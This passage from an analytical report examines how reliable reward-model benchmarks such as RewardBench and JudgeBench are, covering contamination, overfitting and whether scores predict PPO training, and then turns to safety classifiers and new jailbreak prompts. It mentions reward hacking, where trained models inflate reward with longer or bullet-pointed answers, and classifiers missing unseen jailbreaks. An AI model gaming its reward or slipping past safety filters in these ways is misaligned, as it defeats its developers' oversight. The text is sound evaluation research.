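Both RewardBench scores rose, by 0.6 and 0.5 points. These increases are about as large as the benchmark's sampling error, so they don't show that cleaning helped, but they also give no sign that contamination had inflated the original scores. Skywork also removed every remaining match from the other sources and got almost identical results. One weakness of the comparison is that Skywork used a small validation set to decide when to stop training the models on the cleaned data, but doesn't mention using one for the originals.

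Other datasets show the same pattern. The same script found 800 matches in Preference 700K, an older collection. When Skywork trained its two base models on that collection, they scored 86.9 and 88.1, well below the models trained on Skywork's own data.

Cleaning the data would hardly have changed the ranking. Skywork's 27B model led its closest rival by 93.8 to 92.7 before cleaning and by 94.3 to 92.7 afterwards, and its 8B model moved from just behind that rival to just ahead of it. The flag was justified as a warning about the data, but the scores were probably not inflated.

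Careful selection of training pairs had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues (2024) describe filtering the same data further and adding back some discarded Magpie pairs, which raised the 27B model's score to 96.8. Skywork did not release that version, saying that it needed more testing and that it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. Overfitting here means learning features of a benchmark that don't carry over to other answers, which can happen even when the training data contains no prompts copied from the benchmark.

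### Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork's second generation, from July 2025, has eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The flagship, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, had the highest score of any open reward model on all seven benchmarks Skywork used. Skywork trained the other seven models on 26 million curated pairs. For the flagship, it added pairs that it had first discarded and then reversed, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one.

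In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang found the results too good to be true. Scores on the seven benchmarks are not all closely correlated. Skywork's own analysis gave a correlation of only 0.03 between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, a test based on votes from Chatbot Arena, yet the flagship led both. JudgeBench particularly surprised Wang because models usually solve its hard problems by reasoning at length, while a reward model does only about as much computation as a chatbot does to write one word.

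Wang could not search the unreleased training data, so he looked for a detail of JudgeBench that a model might have memorized. Its knowledge section has 154 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. JudgeBench's developers added an instruction to each question to repeat the answer letter five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still stated its choice once, so a model that judged the answers on their content should have scored about the same.

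| Reward model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40M (flagship) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First-generation Llama 8B, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First-generation Llama 8B, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

### Could the difference be chance?

Each question is worth 0.65 points. The flagship lost 21 questions overall, and the V2 Llama 8B, which has the same base model, lost 7. Let b be the number of questions that a model judged correctly only before the deletion, and c the number it judged correctly only afterwards. With n questions, the standard error of the drop is

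√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Wang doesn't report b (judgements that went from right to wrong after the deletion) or c (those that went from wrong to right), but we can estimate a range for the standard error. If the deletion never turned a wrong judgement into a right one, then b = 21 and c = 0 for the flagship, and the standard error is 2.8 points. If the judgements before and after were unrelated, it would be 5.0 points. The drop of 13.6 points is therefore between 2.7 and 4.9 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

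The flagship fell 9.1 points further than the V2 Llama 8B, but this comparison is less certain. If the two models' changes are independent, the standard error of the difference is between 3.2 and 7.1 points, which makes the gap 1.3 to 2.8 standard errors. Wang could settle this by publishing the results for each question.

### What else could explain the drop?

Every model in the table lost at least 4.6 points, so the deleted text was of some use. For instance, answers that followed the instruction correctly may have been right more often, in which case a reward model that gives more weight to instruction-following would lose more without the text. But this is unlikely to explain a drop three times as large, because the flagship and the V2 Llama 8B score similarly on RewardBench 2's instruction-following test (67.8 and 66.2).

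Wang also suggests that the base model, Llama 3.1, had already been trained on benchmark material before Skywork trained it further. As evidence, Wang cites gaps between Llama and Qwen3 models of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. But the Llama model in that comparison is the flagship, which had extra data. Between models trained on the same pairs, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. Contamination of the base model also can't explain why the flagship fell further than another model built on the same base.

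That leaves the extra training pairs, which may have included JudgeBench questions. They may instead have included other multiple-choice questions with the same instruction, which would teach the model the format without contamination. Skywork acknowledges that it did not thoroughly check the reversed pairs and that they may be noisy.

If the 14 additional questions that the flagship lost are a fair measure of its inflation, its overall score on JudgeBench's 350 questions would be four points too high, at about 82% instead of 78%. The corrected score would fall below the 80.9% of OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. It would still be above the 74% that Wang gives as the best earlier result for a reward model of this type, but the flagship's lead over that model would shrink by about half.

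Wang had a stake in the rankings. He is the lead author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 papers, which released preference data and a competing reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Skywork lists that model in its tables among those it beat. In his market-for-lemons argument, Wang also says the leaderboards put open-data releases like NVIDIA's at a disadvantage. His stake doesn't affect the arithmetic, and anyone can repeat the test because the models and JudgeBench are public.

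### What Skywork checked

Skywork used Lambert's script to remove every training pair that shared a 13-word sequence with a prompt from any of its benchmarks. This is a looser filter than the seven-word search of 2024. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes such searches as the standard method and reports several overlaps that an eight-word search found between well-known training sets and tests. It also describes how these searches can miss a benchmark's mathematics problems when a training set contains them with the numbers changed. According to Wang, they can also miss paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

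A revised version of Skywork's 2025 report describes a stricter search. Skywork looked for sequences of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts, then used a language model to discard coincidences. It concluded that none of the newly flagged pairs was real contamination and that about 23% of the pairs flagged in the first round had been false alarms. The language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, came out after Skywork had released its reward models, so Skywork ran this search after preparing the data.

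The revision also addresses another of Wang's complaints by adding an appendix with tests of chatbots trained with the reward models. Neither that appendix nor the one on decontamination mentions the JudgeBench experiment. The stricter search is reassuring about copied text, but it would not detect a model that had learned the five-letter format from other questions.

### The evidence from unseen prompts

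The best evidence in Skywork's favour comes from RewardBench 2. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. The V2 Llama 8B, which lost 4.6 points in Wang's test, leads the table that Malik and colleagues published, with 84.1 against 82.1 for the runner-up. The flagship is not in their table, and its 86.5 is Skywork's own figure. For models in both tables, Skywork's figures are within 0.2 points of theirs.

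The winning model leads by only two points, and its score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, calculated from the number of items in each section, so the top two models could easily be in the opposite order. But a model that had only memorised older benchmarks would not have come close to the top.

Overfitting could still have exaggerated its lead on the older tests. The next table compares the V2 Llama 8B with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the best average among earlier open reward models in Skywork's report. The last column gives the share of the older model's errors that the newer one eliminated.

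| Benchmark | INF-ORM 70B | V2 Llama 8B | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 27% |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 32% |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 80.0 | 33% |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 64.2 | 77.3 | 37% |
| PPE Correctness (checkable answers) | 64.4 | 83.4 | 53% |
| RMB (49 kinds of everyday task) | 70.5 | 86.4 | 54% |
| RM-Bench (small errors, varied style) | 75.4 | 92.8 | 71% |

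The improvement on the newest benchmark is about a third, close to the result on JudgeBench. RM-Bench stands out, and overfitting would be most likely there because its prompts come from tests that had been public for years. But the benchmarks also measure different abilities, and Skywork may have improved some abilities more than others.

The RM-Bench result has little independent confirmation. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists exactly the same figures for the V2 models as Skywork, so its figures probably come from Skywork. It also reports a new score of 66.9 on RM-Bench for a Gemma 2 9B model trained on Skywork's old v0.2 data. Skywork reports 86.1 for the same base model trained on the new data, which suggests that the unreleased pairs account for most of the gain. Outsiders would need to see those pairs to tell whether they taught the model to judge better or to recognise the test.

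### Did developers capture the first RewardBench?

Malik and colleagues compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench for other developers' models and for models they had trained themselves without tuning them to either benchmark. The scores agreed less closely for the other developers' models. The researchers read this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

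The comparison is flawed because Malik and colleagues trained their own models in one controlled setup, with a handful of base models and two collections of data. Those models' scores on the two versions would tend to correlate anyway. The outside models are much more varied, and many have nearly the same score on the first version, which weakens the correlation.

Skywork's 2025 report gives scores on both versions of RewardBench for 24 earlier reward models, none of them from Ai2. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87, but it is only 0.55 among the 11 models that score above 92 on the first version. The first version could still separate good models from poor ones, but its ranking of the top models meant much less. For example, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks second of the 24 on the first version and eighth on the second.

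Capture and the narrow range of scores could each explain part of this. The drop of about 20 points between the versions is also poor evidence of capture. A model that scores the right answer above a wrong one 95% of the time will score it above three wrong ones only 86% of the time if its errors are independent, so the change of format alone could account for nine points of the drop.

### Rewording the questions

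Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested overfitting more directly. They altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then ran ten of the top models from December 2024 on the altered items. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or text translated into Spanish and back. Others are deliberate traps, such as ending each line of the correct code with the comment "bad" and each line of the faulty code with "good".

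The most damaging evidence comes from RewardBench's 447 mathematics items. In every one, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong solution puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". A reward model could get all of them right by choosing the solution with the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in some cases. Mathematics makes up an eighth of the headline score, so a loss of 22 points there would lower the headline score by almost three points. Removing the cue would probably lower accuracy less than swapping the formats, because the swap makes the cue point to the wrong solution.

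The classifier with the best original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. But the seven classifiers compared had similar accuracy to begin with, so even harmless changes could have reordered them.

Fragility of this kind doesn't prove that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own on HelpSteer2, a general set of rated conversations, and it was fragile too. They then trained a second version to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If s is the human rating, r the model's score for the original answer and r′ its score for the paraphrase, this version minimises

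(r − s)² + 10 (r − r′)²

| Section | Standard model, original items | Standard model, altered items | Paraphrase-trained model, original items | Paraphrase-trained model, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The second model does better on altered items in three of the four sections but worse on the original items in all four, so a leaderboard that uses only the original items would rank it lower. This is a more serious problem for the rankings than the fall in scores, because a developer can lose rank by making a model more robust.

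Later work has extended these results without repeating the original test on the same models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used reWordBench to compare training methods on its own reward models, built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied ten similar changes to a different benchmark, RM-Bench, and tested 26 reward models. Instead of accuracy, they measured confidence, the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the preferred answer. A model can lose confidence and still choose correctly, so this test detects weakness before accuracy falls.

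On chat prompts, 22 of the 26 models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence under at least one change to the answers' wording, language or layout. The significance marks in the results table show that 15 of those also lost a significant amount when only the prompts changed, but the figure in the paper's text is 21. Translation and synonyms did the most harm.

Skywork's V2 Llama 8B was among the 15, and its losses were similar to those of several older models of its size. The test did not include the flagship. Two of the four models with no significant loss were Skywork's first-generation 27B models, one trained on the contaminated data and the other on the cleaned version.

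## Does a high benchmark score make a reward model better for training?

Even without contamination, a benchmark score measures only how often a reward model ranks other people's test answers correctly, while the developer who downloads the model wants a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict that improvement in the two main uses of a reward model, best-of-N sampling and RLHF. The scores were a good guide for best-of-N but a poor one for RLHF, where the three top-scoring reward models hardly improved the language model.

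### Picking the best of sixteen answers

In the best-of-16 test, the 113 reward models chose among answers to seven public tests, which covered mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning puzzles, instruction-following and general chat. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's Factuality section predicted the results best, and scores on its Math section strongly predicted results in mathematics and code.

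The wide range of reward models tested helps explain the high correlation. Malik and colleagues publish individual results for 17 of the models, which give a correlation of 0.92. Without the three models trained on deliberately reversed preferences, it falls to 0.66. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing among good reward models.

The other is the language model that wrote the answers, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but too many of the sixteen answers were then correct, leaving few wrong ones for the reward models to filter out. Best-of-N with a strong chatbot on easy questions will therefore gain less from a better reward model.

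### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO 17 times, using a different reward model each time, and averaged each resulting model's scores across nine tests. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Language model after PPO |
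|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with Skywork's data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the models trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points. The best training result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Two reward models with identical listed settings led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3 after training, so most of the differences in training results within this group are probably noise.

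The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that learned from reversed preferences. The score separates broken reward models from working ones, but among the working ones, higher scores tend to go with worse PPO results, because the mismatched models in the last two rows score well and give poor PPO results. The original RewardBench is even worse here, ranking all five mismatched models above all nine in the top row, although all five gave worse results.

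Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. They define lineage narrowly, treating Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as different lineages even though both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. In the cleanest comparison, which held the preference data and training settings fixed, two Tulu-based reward models scored about 60 on the benchmark, and the language model scored 59.5 and 60.3 after training with them. The Llama-based reward model scored 69.4 on the benchmark, but the language model scored 56.4 after training with it. The gap remained when Ai2 weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

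That is a large effect, but the evidence comes from three reward models, one mismatched base and one language model. The cause is also unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rate answers from their own base model a little higher than other reward models do, so a Llama-based reward model might favor Tulu's answers because they resemble Llama's.

### Taking the recipe

They advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe (its training data and settings) rather than its checkpoint (the downloadable trained file). Developers apply the recipe to a copy of the language model they already have.

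The 17 runs include a direct test of this advice. Two Llama-based reward models, trained for one epoch on the combined Skywork and Tulu data, scored 72.9 and 71.9 on the benchmark and gave PPO results of 54.5 and 55.8. The same recipe applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT produced a reward model that scored 67.9, four or five points lower, but gave a PPO result of 60.4, about five points higher.

Following the advice requires the training data, so it isn't possible with Skywork-Reward-V2 or other releases that include weights but not data. For PPO, a release with open data may therefore be more useful even if it scores slightly lower.

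### A test with human voters

The lineage rule may not extend to other training methods. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. The language model wrote sixteen answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model then built its own training set by labelling its top-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and another answer, drawn at random by rank, as rejected. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models over six days in September 2024.

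Five reward models raised the language model's Arena score by between 11 and 38 points. The other four left it 2 to 6 points lower, within the margin of error. Those four included Nemotron-4-340B, the largest of the nine, and both of Skywork's first-generation models, despite their high rank on RewardBench. Shared lineage with the language model doesn't explain the pattern. Skywork's 8B reward model and the language model both came from Llama 3.1 8B, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, added 26 points.

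RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Frick and colleagues therefore built a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines votes from Chatbot Arena with questions with checkable answers. They report a 77% correlation between PPE and the voters' judgments.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metric and subject on the same nine results, so the best correlation is likely to be partly luck. Chatbot Arena supplied the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final evaluation, so benchmark scores were more likely to match the final results than they would be for a developer with different users.

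### Same scores, opposite results

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they name the better answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%) and the human votes in PPE (65.2% and 65.1%).

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the reward model for training Qwen3-8B in the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Qwen3-8B's average on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

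Lai and colleagues trace the difference to what they call spurious correctness, where a reward model picks the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user describes a presentation that went badly. The better answer is the kinder one, but the reward model chooses it for its bullet points. A language model trained on such judgements can learn to add bullet points. To measure spurious correctness, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each item and check the reward model's explanation against it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed the check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

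They then correlated benchmark results with the outcome of training. For plain accuracy, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark. It was lowest for PPE's human votes, at 0.22, far below the 77% that Frick and colleagues had found with other models and another training method. For a stricter score, which counts a choice only if the explanation also passes, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96.

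Much of the contrast comes from the one run that collapsed. Across the six other reward models for which Lai and colleagues publish averages, plain accuracy correlates with the training result at 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92. The stricter score is still better, but by much less. Accuracy failed badly in only one case, but it is the kind of case a developer most needs a warning about. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the model it trained, which may have helped it. The stricter score can't be used for ordinary reward models, because they give no explanations.

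Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem with ordinary reward models. Higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, and how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more. When trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and results on a mathematics exam were about 3% higher.

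### Personal preferences

General benchmarks assume one answer is better for everybody. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds 2,830 pairs in which both answers are sound but only one suits the particular user. It ranks six reward models by accuracy on these pairs and compares that ranking with the rankings after best-of-16 selection and after PPO.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-16 | Rank correlation with PPO |
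|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena, personalised version | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalised version | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a language model, but six reward models are too few to support that claim. Even if the benchmark ranking were unrelated to the ranking by how well the models steer, a rank correlation of 0.37 or more would turn up about a quarter of the time. They respond that each reward model's accuracy is precise because it comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That is true, but it doesn't make up for testing so few reward models. The language model was also very small, with half a billion parameters.

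### Why equal accuracy can have unequal effects

Accuracy gives every wrong ranking the same weight. Training does not, because it depends on which answers the language model actually writes and how far their scores are from the average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work this out for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In a simplified version where the answers share no features, the push on each answer is

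push = share of answers × (score − average score)

An answer that gets a positive push in training tends to become more common. Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, with true quality 10, 2 and 0. Reward models A and B each rank two of the three possible pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 67%, and they use the same three scores.

| Answer | Share at the start | True quality | Score from A | Push from A | Score from B | Push from B |
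|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 30% | 10 | 1 | −0.69 | 10 | +1.98 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 2 | 10 | +2.01 | 0 | −1.02 |
| Bad | 40% | 0 | 0 | −1.32 | 1 | −0.96 |

Training with A moves the language model towards mediocre answers, and average quality eventually falls from 3.6 to 2. Training with B moves it towards excellent answers, and average quality rises from 3.6 to 10. B wrongly scores bad answers above mediocre ones, but both score below B's average of 3.4, so training discourages both.

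Shang and colleagues call such errors benign. Most errors about answers that the language model almost never writes are also benign. Shang and colleagues also prove that some errors help. Suppose 1% of the language model's answers are excellent, 30% are mediocre and 69% are bad, and a perfect reward model scores them 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44, and training pushes the model toward mediocre answers 26 times as strongly as toward excellent ones. The language model first settles on mediocre answers and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave mediocre answers the lowest score would prevent this.

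### The spread of the scores

A third reward model, C, scores the three answers in the example 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9. The order is right, so its accuracy is 100%. But the scores are so close together that its push on the excellent answer is 0.033, a sixtieth of B's, and training makes very little progress.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They measure the variance of a reward model's scores across the answers that a particular language model tends to write, after putting all reward models on a common scale. The time that training needs to improve the answers by a given amount is at least proportional to

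variance^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum. The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model can train another slowly, which no single ranking can show.

Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. With C, it would select the excellent answer every time, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This fits the RewardBench 2 results, where the benchmark score predicted best-of-16 performance much better than it predicted PPO performance.

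In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with six reward models, using ArmoRM in place of human judgement. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as typical, because one of the six was an artificial reward model that, like C, ranked outputs perfectly but scored them close together.

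High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance with every language model they tried. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in true quality. In longer training runs, an inaccurate reward model can eventually make the answers worse.

### Harm-aware accuracy

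Shang and colleagues turned their theory into a new metric. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if every answer that should have lost scores below the language model's average. An item counts as correct when

highest score of a worse answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, average score)

In the example, A stays at 67%, because it gives the mediocre answer 10 and its average is only 3.3. B rises to 100%.

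To test the metric, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the judge. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. But for every version of accuracy they tried, the rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Giving less weight to unlikely answers, another change based on the theory, did not help consistently.

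Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Developers who have preference labels for their own prompts can use this finding without adopting the new metric, but leaderboard maintainers cannot easily do so. Maintainers also could not publish one harm-aware score per reward model, because the score changes with the language model.

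### The benchmark as a first filter

Benchmarks are usually defended as a way to shortlist reward models, because it would be too expensive to train a model with every candidate and have people vote on the results. Frick and colleagues could afford to test only nine reward models that way. Running RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model and 30 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one.

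The benchmark works for rejecting bad reward models. In Ai2's PPO test, the three reward models that scored 42 or less all produced worse trained models than the nine Tulu-based ones that scored 49.8 or more. This fits the theory, since a model trained with a reward model that often prefers bad answers will eventually learn to give them. However, those three reward models were deliberately made bad. Most reward models that a developer would consider score far above 50 on RewardBench 2, so this filter rejects few of them.

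Choosing reward models by highest benchmark score can lead to worse training results. The three top-scoring models of Ai2's 17 were all built on Llama, and using them for PPO gained at most 2.3 points, while nine others gained at least 5.4. A sensible approach is to set a minimum score, check that the base model and training prompts match, and then do a short training run with each of the few models that remain.

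### What a model card can claim

The evidence supports different claims for different uses.

| Use | What a high score supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Better picks on average, if the language model's answers vary in quality | A real advantage over a rival that scores a point or two less |
| RLHF with PPO or a similar algorithm | The reward model is probably not broken | Better training than a rival with a lower but decent score |
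| Labelling pairs for DPO | Some promise if the score is from PPE, on the evidence of nine reward models | Any advantage from a high rank on RewardBench |
| Serving individual users' preferences | Very little so far | A prediction of results after selection or training |

A model card that calls its model "state of the art for RLHF" because of a leaderboard score claims more than anyone has shown. For PPO, the name of the base model and a description of the training prompts are more useful than another point of benchmark accuracy. To support a stronger claim, developers have to train a language model with the reward model and report which language model they used.

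## Do safety classifiers keep their scores on data they have not seen?

A safety classifier does the same job in deployment as in a benchmark, so its benchmark score should be a more direct guide to how well it will work than a reward model's score, which is used to predict the outcome of a whole training run. But this depends on the messages in deployment resembling those in the benchmark, and people who want harmful answers keep changing their prompts.

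### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, and Young rates it the best at generalising.

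Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are safe, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything gets most safe prompts right, which raises its accuracy much more on the public set than on the new one. Recall, the share of harmful prompts flagged, doesn't depend on the number of safe prompts. Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but the last two columns below show the ranges consistent with the published accuracies and totals. The table covers the nine classifiers with published scores on both sets, and all figures are percentages.

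| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 47–49 | 22–30 |
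| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |

Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but flagged about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its drop is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The three strongest classifiers did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, with recall falling by 31 to 62 points.

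A small gap is also a poor reason to choose a classifier. Random guessing would score 50% on both sets, a gap of zero, and would beat Qwen3Guard on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was close to 50% on both sets. Young reports that the model flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. For the remaining 38% or so, the study's software presumably could not read the model's output as either label.

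### Why the gap does not prove contamination

The new prompts differ from the public ones in kind and difficulty as well as age. Young wrote them to test styles of attack expected to succeed. Across all ten classifiers, the error rate was between 77% and 97% in the five hardest new categories. But error rates also vary widely among the public datasets. They were between 9% and 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench and 57% for a collection of real jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safety training. Error rates on two public datasets can therefore differ by 30 points or more.

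Contamination could still explain some of the fall, but so could ordinary learning. A classifier trained on many jailbreaks of one style should recognise that style better than another, even if it has never seen the test items. Young accepts that the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about eight points on the new prompts. Fresh prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty would better separate the two explanations.

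Some developers have searched their own training data and found contamination. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data contained 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. The developers had collected the test files as training data and didn't notice until they audited their sources. They then left both benchmarks out of their results. The overlap between RewardBench and Skywork's data, by contrast, involved prompts without the benchmark's answers.

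When only a small part of a benchmark appears in a classifier's training data, the effect on its score can be small. The audit in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found 27.1% of one Russian benchmark in the classifier's training data, including 200 word-for-word copies, but only 3.2% of ToxicChat and 0.4% of OpenAI Moderation. The overlap changed the OpenAI Moderation score by less than 0.005. The classifier's developers had screened the training data against four of their own test sets but not against the public benchmarks. Their audit cannot detect translated copies.

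*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures the overlap for released detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system abandon its instructions.

### Holding out whole datasets

An experimenter who controls the training data can avoid Young's problem by scoring the same items twice, once with related items in the training data and once without. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text.

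The score is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(a random harmful item scores higher than a random safe item)

Suppose two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.6, and two safe ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful item scores higher in three of the four harmful–safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

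Fomin's classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the items, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC fell to 0.912 in the held-out dataset test, where Fomin tested on each dataset after training on all the others. The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Both tests used the same items, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop.

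This experiment tested classifiers called probes, not released products. A probe is a small statistical model, here a logistic regression, that takes as its input the internal activity of a language model processing a prompt. The result was similar for probes on four language models.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
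| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation hardly distinguishes the four, while the held-out test puts nine points between the best and the worst.

### How a classifier learns the dataset instead of the harm

Suppose all the safe training items are business emails and all the harmful ones are chat messages. A classifier can get every item right by recognising emails. Cross-validation won't reveal this shortcut, because the test items come from the same two sources. If the next dataset contains harmful emails, the classifier will label them all safe.

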